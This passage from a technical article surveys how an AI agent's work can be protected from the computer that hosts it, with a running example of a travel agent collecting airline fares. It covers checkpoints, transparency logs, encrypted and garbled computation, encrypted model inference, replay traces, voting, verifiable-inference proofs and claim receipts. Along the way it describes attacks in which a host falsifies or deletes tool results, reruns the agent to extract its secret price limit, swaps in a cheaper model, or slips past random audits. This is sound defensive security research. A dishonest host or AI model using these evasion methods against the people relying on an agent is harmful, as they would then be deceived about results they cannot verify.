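Signed checkpoints added 49 milliseconds per tool call in the agent harness OpenClaw and about 62 in another, Hermes. In other tests, OpenClaw averaged 3.8 seconds per call, including the model's text generation, so the checkpoints slowed it by about 1.3%. Hua and colleagues made these measurements locally, and a traveller on another continent would add network delay to every call.

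The hashes on the blockchain protect users who do not keep checkpoints, but they leave each record exposed for a while. The table gives results for short Hermes sessions of 20 file writes.

| When the software writes to the blockchain | Fee per session | Average wait for a record | Longest wait (average over sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 records or 30 seconds | $0.0051 | 12.5 s | 33.9 s |
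| Every 30 records or 60 seconds | $0.0038 | 11.3 s | 41.4 s |
| Only at the end | $0.0009 | 12.0 s | 46.8 s |

The average waits are similar because the sessions were short and the software sends one commitment at a time, so records written in the meantime wait for the next one. In a session of several hours, committing only at the end would leave the first records exposed for hours. Filing a claim cost about half a cent, and the verdict cost about a fifth of a cent.

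The traveller's computer has to stay online throughout, since the agent cannot make a call until that computer has stored the checkpoint. A traveller who wants to go offline needs someone else to receive the commitments.

### A log that outsiders can check

A transparency log, the kind of record Sello sends its receipts to, can fill that role. Its operator regularly publishes a signed hash of everything in the log, built as a Merkle tree like the ones Agent Flight Recorder uses for its batches. Anyone can ask for two kinds of proof.

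Suppose the log contains only the records of the first four fares, with hashes L₁ to L₄. The operator computes:

A = H(L₁ ‖ L₂)  
B = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)  
R₄ = H(A ‖ B)

and publishes the root R₄.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. The traveller has the record of Airline 2's fare and hashes it to get L₂. The operator supplies L₁ and B, and the traveller computes H(H(L₁ ‖ L₂) ‖ B) and compares the result with R₄. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log. For a million entries it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash has 256 bits.

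A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. When the fifth fare arrives, the new root is R₅ = H(R₄ ‖ L₅). The operator supplies L₅, and the traveller, who kept R₄, repeats the calculation. If the operator had dropped Airline 3's record, the first four places would no longer hash to R₄, and the operator could not feasibly find other records that hash to it. Proofs for logs of other sizes need a few more hashes but work the same way.

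Neither proof shows that the log contains every record the agent made. To show this, the harness has to number its records and finish with one that gives the total. The traveller can then check for gaps and for a missing final record.

The operator could also keep two versions of the log, one with Airline 2's fare and one without, and show each to different people. Each version would pass its own consistency checks. People can discover this only by comparing the roots they have received, so logs need independent witnesses who collect and co-sign the roots. A travel site that runs its own log without witnesses can wait and choose which version to show. A public blockchain avoids this problem because its users agree on a single history, but they must pay a fee for every commitment.

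Logs may also add new entries in batches. Until the next batch, the operator can offer only a signed promise to include the entry. If the operator breaks that promise, the traveller can prove it but may still not have the record.

### What can still vanish

How much the travel site can remove depends mostly on when the evidence leaves its machine.

| When a commitment leaves the machine | What the site can remove unnoticed |
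|---|---|
| At the end of the session | Any result |
| Every 10 records or 30 seconds | Results since the last commitment |
| After each call | The latest result, if the site sees it and sends nothing |
| Before each call | No announced call, though the site can still falsify its result |

Even under the last arrangement, the site can cheat by finding out the fares in advance. It could ask Airline 2 for a price an hour earlier, learn that it is $380, and then steer the agent away from Airline 2. It could also rehearse the task in private and replay the run it likes best, with each checkpoint on schedule. The traveller can make steering harder by fixing the list of airlines before the session starts, but this does not prevent rehearsals. To detect those, the traveller would need either the airlines to report how many requests they received, or signed replies that include a fresh random number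 from the traveller.

Results can also disappear inside a single tool call. Hua and colleagues point out that their system records a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) but cannot check what the command did. If the agent runs one script that fetches all five fares and prints only four, the record of that call will be complete and every checkpoint will match. The traveller is better protected if the agent makes a separate tool call for each airline, so that each fare has its own checkpoint.

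## Keeping the agent's computation secret from the host

Checkpoints and signatures make it harder for a host to alter or delete what an agent has collected, but the host can still read the agent's instructions. If the traveller's agent may pay up to $415, an airline that finds this limit in the agent's memory has no reason to quote $380.

In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin proposed a way for a host to run a program without learning what the program computes. The originator encrypts a function f and sends it to the host. The host evaluates the encrypted function on its own input x and gets an encrypted result, which only the originator can decrypt to obtain f(x). Tate and Xu, in *Mobile Agent Security Through Multi-Agent Cryptographic Protocols*, credit Sander and Tschudin with introducing such cryptographic protocols for mobile agents.

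### A polynomial the host cannot read

Sander and Tschudin's method works for polynomials and for ratios of polynomials. It needs additively homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone turn the encryptions of two numbers into an encryption of their sum without decrypting either. Paillier's scheme, published in 1999, is a convenient example. The public key is a number n, the product of two large secret primes, and the encryption of a number a is

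E(a) = (1 + an) · rⁿ mod n²

where r is a random number. Multiplying two encryptions, made with random numbers r and s, gives

E(a) · E(b) = (1 + an)(1 + bn) · (rs)ⁿ = (1 + (a + b)n) · (rs)ⁿ mod n²

The term abn² drops out because it is a multiple of n², so the product is an encryption of a + b. Multiplying x copies of E(a) together gives an encryption of ax, so E(a)ˣ = E(ax).

Suppose the traveller ranks flights by a secret score, and the lowest score wins:

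f(p, s) = p + 40s + 20s²

Here p is the fare in dollars and s is the number of stops. The agent carries E(1), E(40) and E(20). An airline with a $380 fare and two stops computes

E(1)³⁸⁰ · E(40)² · E(20)⁴ = E(380 + 80 + 80) = E(540)

The airline knows its fare and stops, and it can see that the score depends on p, s and s². But it does not learn the numbers 40 and 20, so it cannot work out how much more the traveller would pay for a direct flight. The traveller can also hide which terms matter by adding terms with a coefficient of zero, because E(0) looks like any other encryption.

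### From polynomials to circuits

Many decisions, such as whether a fare is below a limit, are awkward to write as polynomials. A Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates such as AND and OR that work on bits, is a more general form. In 1999 Sander, Young and Yung extended the idea to circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest path from input to output grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The encrypted data grew by a constant factor at each layer of gates, so it stayed manageable only in shallow circuits.

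In 2000 Cachin, Camenisch, Kilian and Müller presented a method that works for all circuits of polynomial size, whatever their depth. According to Xu and Tate's *Universally Composable Secure Mobile Agent Computation* (2004), the four were the first to propose implementing an agent's code as encrypted circuits, now usually called garbled circuits. The technique comes from Andrew Yao's earlier work on two-party computation.

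In a garbled circuit, every wire has two random strings, one standing for 0 and one for 1. Only the person who built the circuit knows which is which. For an AND gate with input wires A and B and output wire C, the builder makes this table:

| A | B | A AND B | What the builder stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | C₀, encrypted with A₀ and B₀ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | C₀, encrypted with A₀ and B₁ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | C₀, encrypted with A₁ and B₀ |
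| 1 | 1 | 1 | C₁, encrypted with A₁ and B₁ |

The builder shuffles the four encrypted entries and sends only those. A host that holds A₁ and B₀ can open one entry, which gives it C₀. It cannot tell whether C₀ stands for 0 or 1, but it can use the string as an input to the next gate. The builder can reveal which bits the circuit's final output strings stand for, or keep that secret.

With such a circuit, White's camera agent could have compared prices along the way while keeping them secret. The circuit compares the lowest price so far with a new one and keeps the lower, without revealing the old price or the result to the host. Tate and Xu estimated that each circuit hiding a 32-bit lowest bid would take less than 9 kilobytes. The rest of the agent can remain ordinary code.

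### Secret does not mean correct

The airline in the polynomial example could enter a false fare. It could also ignore the function and encrypt a score of 1 with the traveller's public key, which would make its flight look best. Or it could discard the answer. The traveller would see a valid encryption in the first two cases and nothing in the third.

Homomorphic encryption also makes it easier to tamper with other hosts' answers. If Airline 5 finds Airline 2's E(540) in the agent, it can multiply that value by E(100). The traveller will then decrypt Airline 2's score as 640, although Airline 5 never learned the original. Airline 2 can prevent this by signing its encrypted score, but its signature would not show that it had calculated the score correctly.

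The traveller could check the calculation by asking Airline 2 to sign its fare and number of stops, then working out the score at home, but this would make the encrypted function unnecessary. An encrypted function is more useful when the host's input is too large to send or the host wants to keep it private, as with a search through an airline's whole booking database. The originator then cannot repeat the calculation and needs other proof that the host did it correctly.

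### Ten runs to find a price limit

In the schemes described so far, only the originator learns the agent's result. But a shopping agent often has to reveal its decision to the host. An airline, for example, must know whether it has sold a ticket. Algesheimer, Cachin and colleagues (2001) point out in *Cryptographic security for mobile code* that encrypted functions do not handle this case, and argue that no software carried by the agent can handle it without outside help.

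Let x be the agent's secret, y the host's input and h(x, y) the answer that the host may see. For the traveller, x is the price limit, y is the fare and the answer is "buy" or "refuse". Their argument runs as follows:

1. The traveller does not know the fare in advance, so the encrypted agent must give the right answer for every possible y.
2. If the agent contacts nobody while it runs, everything needed to compute those answers is already on the host.
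3. The host can copy the agent and run each copy on a different y.
4. Each run is identical to an honest run by a host whose input really was that y, so the agent has no way to recognise the dishonest ones.
5. The host can therefore learn h(x, y) for as many values of y as it likes, when it was supposed to learn only one.

The argument does not depend on any weakness in the encryption. A host can find the price limit without decrypting anything, by binary search. Suppose the limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, and the agent buys at any fare up to the limit. Each run eliminates half the remaining possibilities, so ten runs are enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With a limit of $415, the search goes like this:

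| Run | Fare tried | Answer | Range left for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $513 | Refuse | $1–512 |
| 2 | $257 | Buy | $257–512 |
| 3 | $385 | Buy | $385–512 |
| 4 | $449 | Refuse | $385–448 |
| 5 | $417 | Refuse | $385–416 |
| 6 | $401 | Buy | $401–416 |
| 7 | $409 | Buy | $409–416 |
| 8 | $413 | Buy | $413–416 |
| 9 | $415 | Buy | $415–416 |
| 10 | $416 | Refuse | $415 |

The airline deletes these ten copies and quotes $415 to the original agent, which accepts. The traveller pays $35 more than the airline would otherwise have charged and receives a valid record of one purchase. Tate and Xu call this a re-computation attack.

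Something outside the host's control has to stop it from running the agent on more than one input. This could be tamper-resistant hardware on the host. Otherwise, the agent must contact the originator or a third party before it can finish the computation.

### A service that decrypts one input

Contacting the originator would keep the traveller online, so Algesheimer and colleagues proposed a secure computation service, an independent company that could help many different agents. For the fare agent, the protocol works roughly as follows:

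1. The traveller builds a garbled circuit that compares a fare with the secret limit. Each bit of the fare has two strings, one for 0 and one for 1. The traveller encrypts all these strings with the service's public key and puts them in the agent with the circuit.
2. The airline writes its fare in binary. For $380 this is 0101111100, so it selects the encrypted string for 0 in the first pair, the one for 1 in the second, and so on.
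3. It sends the ten selected strings to the service, which decrypts them and sends them back. The service refuses to decrypt the other string in any pair.
4. The airline runs the circuit with the ten strings and learns whether the agent will buy. If the agent has to remember something secret, the circuit also produces new strings, which the next airline's circuit accepts as input.

To try $513, the airline would need the strings it did not choose the first time. It can copy the agent, but without the service's help every copy works only for $380.

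The service sees random strings, so on its own it learns neither the fare nor the limit. But it must not collude with either side. If it decrypted both strings in every pair for the airline, the airline could run the binary search again. If it showed the traveller which strings the airline had selected, the traveller could read the airline's input. Revealing that input matters little when it is a fare the airline is quoting anyway, but more when it is a private customer record.

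Algesheimer and colleagues described the protocol as quite practical for small functions. The harder part is probably finding a service that the traveller and all the airlines trust.

Tate and Xu replaced the service with a group of agents. The originator sends out n agents and divides the decryption key among them, so that at least t agents have to cooperate to decrypt a string. They set the threshold at

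t = ⌈(n + s)/2⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The protocol is then safe as long as fewer than s hosts collude.

Suppose one agent goes to each of the five airlines and s = 3, so t = 4. If Airlines 2 and 5 collude, they have two shares of the key and need two more to decrypt a string. To get both strings in a pair, they would need help from four honest agents, two for each string, because no honest agent will help with both. Only three honest agents are left. A third dishonest airline would be enough to break the protection. The traveller also needs four of the five agents to be reachable.

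Xu and Tate later gave this design a formal definition of security and a proof. The proof assumes a way of sharing the decryption key that nobody had yet proved secure under the same definition. Their model also requires the originator to choose all the hosts before the agents leave, so it excludes agents that choose their next host as they travel.

Neither design helps much if a single travel site runs all the AI agents, because the site would then hold every share of the key. A traveller who stays online can do the service's job. Usually, though, the traveller can more simply keep the limit at home, have the agent send back the fares, and decide there. The site then never receives the limit, so it can't search for it.

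### Running a language model on encrypted text

An AI agent makes its decisions using a language model, which is far larger than a circuit that compares two numbers. A model with eight billion parameters performs roughly eight billion multiplications for each token (a short piece of text) that it reads or writes.

In encrypted inference, the host usually knows the model, and the secret is the customer's prompt. This is still close to Sander and Tschudin's idea, because if M is the model and k is the agent's secret instruction, the host computes f(x) = M(k, x) without knowing k.

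The model has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, which additive encryption does not allow. Craig Gentry showed in 2009 how to build fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows unlimited addition and multiplication. Most of the recent systems use an FHE scheme called CKKS, which does approximate arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. CKKS cannot directly compute functions such as division or exponentials, so designers replace them with polynomials. An encrypted value can also go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the host has to refresh it with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

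Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, ran Meta's eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. This took 5,890 bootstraps. In the form that the encryption requires, the model's weights would have filled 112 terabytes, but they had a repeating structure that let the researchers compress them to 982 gigabytes. The system produced the first token of its answer in 43 seconds on eight of Nvidia's B200 processors and in 241 seconds on one. Without encryption, one B200 took 0.02 seconds, so the encrypted version took about 12,000 times as long on the same hardware.

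Other groups have since reduced the hardware needed. Themis, an open-source system built by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), processed a prompt of the same length in 366 seconds on one H100, an older Nvidia processor. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a compiler decides how to divide the work among several processors. Processing took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards.

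Those times cover only reading the prompt. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by storing the encrypted results for earlier tokens so that the host does not have to recompute them. It reports 1.61 minutes per token on one A100, an Nvidia processor from 2020.

In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that functions CKKS handles badly took more than 70% of the remaining time. They moved some of these to a second encryption scheme, TFHE, which works on one number at a time and can look up answers in a table. For one such function on 1,024 numbers, CKKS alone took 44.1 seconds and TFHE alone took 57.9 seconds. Using TFHE only for the function's single division and CKKS for the rest took 22.2 seconds. With this method, Llama-3-8B took 5.2 to 6.8 minutes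 per token on one A100, depending on the length of the text.

| System | Encrypted task with Llama-3-8B | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | Read 128 tokens | 8 B200 | 43 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Read 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366 s |
| TurboFHE | Read 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | Read 128 tokens | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s |
| Cachemir | Write one token | 1 A100 | 1.61 min |
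| ROSETTA | Write one token | 1 A100 | 5.2–6.8 min |

ROSETTA may be faster than Cachemir, despite the times in the last two rows. Its researchers, some of whom had also worked on Cachemir, rebuilt the older system and measured 8.2 to 9.8 minutes per token, but they do not explain why this differs from the original 1.61 minutes. Both teams estimated the total from measurements of separate parts of the model, so the figures are best treated as rough. An answer of 100 tokens would take 2.7 hours at 1.61 minutes per token and almost nine hours at 5.2 minutes.

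Memory is another obstacle for agents, because their transcripts are long. Cachemir reports that the stored results for 1,024 encrypted tokens take about 17 gigabytes. A transcript of 32,000 tokens would need more than 500 gigabytes at that rate.

Encrypted computation may take less time when the host supplied most of the text, because only the rest needs to be encrypted. Fan and colleagues cite a system that ran Llama-2-7B on 4,096 tokens but encrypted only the last 128, which took 85 seconds on eight consumer graphics cards. A traveller could leave the airlines' offers readable and encrypt only the instruction that contains the price limit. The instruction would have to come last, because everything the model computes after reading it depends on the secret and must also stay encrypted.

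### Sharing the work between computers

Secure multiparty computation avoids some of the computation that FHE requires by dividing the secret among several computers. Each holds a share that looks random, and they exchange messages to compute the answer together. *PUMA* (2023) ran LLaMA-7B this way with three parties, taking about five minutes per token. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that most evaluations of cryptographic inference still use models no larger than about the size of BERT, a 2018 language model with at most a few hundred million parameters.

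*FuseFSS* (2026) divides the work between two servers, each with its own graphics processor. Running BERT-large on 128 tokens, it took 25.7% less time than Sigma, the previous leading system of its type. It also needed about a quarter less key material, which the servers must receive before every run.

The two servers must not collude, because they could read the prompt by combining their shares. The protection therefore fails if a travel site runs both. The traveller's own computer could replace one server, but it would have to exchange large amounts of data with the site throughout the computation.

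### What a faster system would still reveal

Encrypted inference is quickly getting faster. You et al. ran BERT-Base under encryption in 24.6 seconds on one A100, compared with 602 seconds for a system published in 2025. If encrypted inference with a large model became practical, it would help in some deployments where the host can now read everything. For example, an API router would carry only encrypted text, and a company running an open-weight model could answer a question without seeing it.

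The traveller would still have to worry about tampering. Jayashankar and colleagues assume that the host follows the protocol and tries only to read the data, and Cachemir, ROSETTA and Fan's system make the same assumption. Jayashankar and colleagues state that FHE does not by itself guarantee a correct result. The host could run a cheaper model or change the offers before the model read them. It would also see the lengths of the prompt and the answer, which may be enough to guess what kind of task the agent is doing.

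Tool calls are a more basic problem. When the model decides to ask Airline 2 for a fare, that decision is encrypted too, and the harness on the travel site's computer cannot carry it out until someone with the key decrypts it. If the site had the key, it could read everything, so each decision must go back to the traveller's computer to be decrypted.

The traveller's computer can then send the request to Airline 2 itself, so the travel site only runs the model and never sees what the agent does. Encrypted inference would help most in this arrangement, but the arrangement requires moving the harness off the host. The traveller's computer would also collect the fares directly, which protects them from the site without homomorphic encryption.

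Some agents have to act on the host, such as by editing its files or buying a ticket from its shop. The host necessarily sees those actions and can learn from them. If the host supplies the inputs and sees one yes-or-no decision each time, k decisions can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possible secrets. Ten real decisions to accept or refuse a price therefore reveal as much about the agent's price limit as secretly rerunning the agent ten times would.

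Decrypting each decision at home lets the traveller count the decisions. An agent gives away one bit if it answers one offer and then stops, but it may give away its whole price limit if it haggles through ten. Encryption can therefore protect an agent's reasons for longer if the agent makes few visible decisions, and the traveller can cap the number of decisions only from a computer that the host does not control.

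## Checking that the host ran the agent correctly

Seals and signatures protect a result only once the agent has produced it, so a host can run the agent incorrectly and then put a valid seal on the wrong result. *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) gives the example of an agent that buys flowers. The agent records the cheapest shop so far and replaces it whenever the next shop charges less. A dishonest shop can treat that comparison as true whatever the prices are, so that the agent records it as the cheapest. The originator's signature on the agent's code still verifies, because the shop has not altered the code.

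### Recording a run so that someone can repeat it

Vigna's *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (1998) proposed that each host keep a trace, a record from which the originator can repeat the agent's run. According to Loureiro's *Mobile Code Protection* (2001), Vigna divided the agent's statements into white ones, which use only the agent's own variables, and black ones, which take in something from outside, such as a fare or the time. The trace lists every statement the host ran by number, but gives values only for the black ones, because the originator can work out the rest by running the code.

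Suppose the fare agent keeps only the best offer and arrives at Airline 5 with Airline 2's offer of $380. Airline 5 quotes $390 and tampers with the agent's comparison so that the agent keeps the $390 offer instead.

| Statement | Correct run | Airline 5's run | Value in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the fare | $390 | $390 | $390 |
| Is it below the best so far? | No | Treated as "yes" | None |
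| Best offer at the end | Airline 2, $380 | Airline 5, $390 | None |

The traveller can catch this as follows:

1. Airline 5 hashes the trace and the agent's final state, signs both hashes and sends them on with the agent. It keeps the trace itself.
2. The next host returns a signed message confirming the state it received, so it cannot later claim to have received a different one.
3. If the traveller becomes suspicious after the agent returns, they request the traces, beginning with the first host's, and check each against its signed hash.
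4. The traveller runs the agent again from the state in which it reached that host, supplying the recorded values wherever the code asks for input.
5. If the final state does not match the hash that the host signed, that host is at fault.

The repeated run with an input of $390 leaves Airline 2's offer in place, which contradicts the state that Airline 5 signed. Airline 5 could make the run match that state by recording a quote of $379, but the traveller could then hold it to that price. Airline 5 can still lie safely about inputs that don't commit it to anything, such as the date.

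Every host has to store its traces in case of a dispute, and the traveller has to run the agent again for each check. Jansen and Karygiannis add that tracing does not handle agents with several threads, which run parts of a program at the same time, or systems that optimize code while running it.

### Checks that do not wait for suspicion

A bigger weakness is that the traveller checks only when something looks wrong, and an offer of $390 from Airline 5 looks normal. By the time the traveller checks, the altered agent may also have run on several honest hosts.

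Hohl therefore had each host repeat the previous host's run as soon as the agent arrived. This roughly doubles the work of running the agent, and more than doubles it if the inputs are large. Each airline also has to show its inputs to the next one, which may be a rival, and two dishonest airlines in a row can cover for each other. The traveller's own computer could do the checking instead, but it would have to repeat the whole job, leaving little reason to send an agent. *Certificates for Mobile Code Security* gives this checking to a trusted verification server, which examines the traces for the originator.

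Another option is to check a random sample of the host's work. *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit*, an early system for Java programs, used audits to catch hosts that claimed work they had not done. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies random checks to companies that fine-tune language models for customers. The company commits to every training step and seals the complete record before a public source of random numbers determines which steps it must open for the auditor to recompute. If the company knew the choice earlier, it could do only those steps honestly. It must also be unable to prepare several sealed records and pick one after seeing the random numbers.

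Random checks work well against widespread cheating and badly against a single change. If a host has altered m of N steps and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of catching it is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) uses this formula for checks on the weights of language models. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls and the traveller rechecks 20. If the host altered 100 of them, the traveller will almost certainly notice. If it altered only Airline 2's fare, the chance is 20/200, or 10%. To have a 95% chance of catching that one change, the traveller would have to recheck 190 calls.

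### Several copies and a vote

The originator can also run several copies of the agent on different hosts and accept the majority's answer. With 2f + 1 copies, up to f can be wrong, because the other f + 1 still form a majority. Three copies therefore tolerate one bad host, and five tolerate two.

In *Cryptographic Support for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing* (Minsky, van Renesse and colleagues, 1996), the agent's copies vote after each stage of the journey instead of only at the end. Each host in the next stage takes the majority result as its input, so one bad host in a stage cannot corrupt later stages.

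Voting alone was not enough, because hosts the agent never visited could pretend to belong to the last stage and outvote the real copies. Minsky and colleagues considered having the copies carry shares of a secret to prove where they came from. But dishonest hosts before and after a vote could combine their shares, so the hosts must renew the shares after each vote.

The extra copies sometimes saved time. In one experiment, each host had a 2% chance of being 350 times slower than normal. A single agent took about six times as long as it would have without slow hosts. With three copies voting after every five stops, the delay fell to 20%, because the vote could go ahead without the slowest copy.

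The arithmetic assumes that hosts go wrong independently. If each of three hosts has a 5% chance of cheating, the chance that at least two cheat is 3(0.05)²(0.95) + (0.05)³, or about 0.7%. If one company owns all three, the chance is still 5%, however many copies the traveller sends. Loureiro considered the approach unrealistic for this reason, since the same organisation usually controls all the servers that hold the same data. For example, only Airline 2 has its price list. Hohl adds that separate owners may still run identical systems, so an intruder who can break into one can break into all.

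An AI agent can avoid part of this problem because it sends requests from outside the airline. A traveller could run the same task on machines from three cloud companies and compare the fares each one collected. This would expose one dishonest cloud company, but not an airline that gave all three the same false fare. If all three agents reached their model through the same API router, the router could change all three recommendations. The traveller also couldn't just pick the most common final answer, because three honest runs may produce three different texts.

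### Why a language model does not repeat itself

*Interaction tracing for mobile agent security* proposes recording only a mobile agent's inputs and outputs. An AI agent's transcript is a similar record, and its tool results correspond to Vigna's black statements. The traveller can rerun most of the harness like any other program, but the model is harder to rerun.

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software usually samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. If the host records the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, a checker can repeat those choices.

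The other is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. A computer that kept three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. The order depends on the software and on how many requests the processor is handling together. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that one changed token then changes every later one.

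Hosts can reduce these differences. *LLM-42* (2026) describes serving software that generates tokens quickly, checks them with the same model in a repeatable way, and rolls back when the results differ. The customer sees only tokens that have passed the check. The software makes an honest host easier to audit, but the host has to agree to use it.

Even the file that contains a model's weights may not be reproducible. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* reports a pilot in which honest conversions of one model to lower precision produced three different files, none identical to the published one. Recording the build environment can make an exact comparison possible. Otherwise the checker has to accept a range of files, and someone could change 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights undetected, depending on how many environments the checker allows.

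### Recomputing with a tolerance

A checker can give the model the recorded text and test whether each recorded token was a plausible choice at its position. One different token then does not affect the rest of the comparison. This is also faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process the whole recorded text in a single parallel pass, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains.

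*DiFR* (2025) uses this approach. The provider and the checker share a random seed, so only a few tokens are plausible at each position, and the checker measures how far the recorded tokens differ from those of a trusted copy of the model. The provider does no extra work. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the correct one with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. A second version compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values and needs fewer tokens.

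That result concerns a change that affects the whole answer, but a travel site that replaces "Airline 2" with "Airline 5" may change only one token. If the model gave "Airline 2" a much higher probability, the mismatch should be easy to detect. If the two probabilities were nearly equal, the checker may be unable to distinguish interference from rounding.

Recomputation also requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model never have all three. They need either someone they trust to check the run or a proof they can check without the weights.

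### Proving the computation

Yee suggested in 1997 that hosts return each result with a proof that they computed it correctly, which would be easier to check than repeating the computation. Two years later, Hohl dismissed the idea as impractical because nobody knew an efficient way to construct such proofs. Researchers can now construct them for large language models.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then proves for each request that a model with a known architecture and those weights turns the prompt into the output. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights, but it does not show that they belong to a good model or to the one advertised. For an open-weight model, the customer can check that the weights are the advertised ones by computing the commitment from the published file.

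Proofs from Solberg's system, Sable, cover every generated token, the random choices and where the answer stops. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters, a proof covering 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia server graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. Generating the same answer took 1.86 seconds, so the proof took about 50 times as long. The proof was 134.8 mebibytes, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core.

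A proof also needs exact arithmetic, so Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the host has to serve that version. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg intends them for auditors of open-weight models.

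| System | Task | Processor | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B, 2,048 tokens | A100 | 803 s | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | H100 | 223 s | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | No |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | No |

Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. FlashProve, from Anthropic, is about as fast as Sable by that measure, and its proofs are much smaller, at 18.8 megabytes per request. By default, though, each proof checks only one token of the answer. Agents' transcripts can be very long, and Sable ran out of memory when Solberg tried a sequence of about 32,000 tokens.

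Checking only part of the computation takes less time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the values inside the model and reveals those along one path through it. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a full proof. However, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) warns that with such methods, the committed values can include a false calculation outside the part the customer checks.

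FlashProve-Next, an independent project despite its name, combines random checks with zero-knowledge proofs. It lets the provider serve its normal model and accepts small rounding differences. In tests on five models, it rejected none of about 3.8 million honestly run pieces of computation. But the prototype took 450 seconds to make a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet proved that this faster version hides everything it should.

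At its default settings, FlashProve-Next guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The system is reasonable for catching a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, but it offers little protection against a travel site that changes one fare in an answer of several hundred tokens. Song says the system may miss such small changes.

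A traveller who uses an open-weight model and has access to a suitable processor should usually recompute the answer. This takes much less computation than a full proof and checks every token. Proofs are more useful when the provider keeps the weights secret, or when people without such a processor need to check the result later.

### From the record to the answer

The traveller usually reads the agent's answer, not its transcript. The answer can cite a genuine source and come with an intact transcript even if the two are from different runs. For example, a dishonest site could support "Airline 2 charges $450" with last week's search result and attach this week's transcript.

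Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, link each claim to the record behind it. Their system, EC-Agent, makes a receipt for each claim that contains:

- the claim's exact position in the recorded answer, and its hash;
- the source passage, with its position, hash and wording;
- a hash of everything the agent did up to and including the answer;
- the version of the source and whether the agent had access to it.

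Another hash covers the whole combination, so if anyone moves a claim or a source to another run, the hash no longer matches. In tests, the researchers swapped claims, sources or runs 1,280 times, and the system caught 1,275. When they moved only claims, the combined receipt exposed 99% of the changes, compared with 18% for a citation with a separate transcript. Making and checking a receipt took less than 2 milliseconds, not counting an optional rerun of the agent.

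A valid receipt shows where a claim came from, but not that the source supports it. EC-Agent's simplest test of support requires the source to contain at least half of the claim's words. "Airline 2's cheapest fare is $480" would pass against a source that gives $380, because only the number differs. A stricter test also checks for conflicting numbers, names and statements. On 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had judged, the stricter test accepted 7% of the unsupported claims, while the simplest test accepted 32%. A claim such as "Airline 2 is the cheapest" is harder to check, because it depends on all five fares and on whether the agent left any out.

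Hu and colleagues assume that the software recording the agent's actions is honest. If the travel site changes Airline 2's fare to $480 before recording it, the receipt will correctly link the claim to a false record. The model will also have run correctly on the fares it received, so recomputing its output will give the same result and a proof of the computation will verify. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not cover whether tool outputs are true.

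A proof like Sable's at least establishes which prompt the model received. If Airline 2 has signed a receipt for its reply, the traveller can compare the receipt with the reply in that prompt and discover that someone changed the fare.

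## Running the agent in hardware the host cannot open

A travel site can falsify a fare before the agent records it because the site controls the computer's memory. Sealed hardware would take that control away. In his Sanctuary project in the late 1990s, Yee planned to explore putting a secure coprocessor, a sealed computer with its own processor and memory, inside the server as a "sanctuary" for visiting agents, according to the grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Such devices were already coming onto the market. IBM announced one, the 4758, in the summer of 1997, according to Yee's *Secure Coprocessors Research* (2004).

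### A sealed computer at every airline

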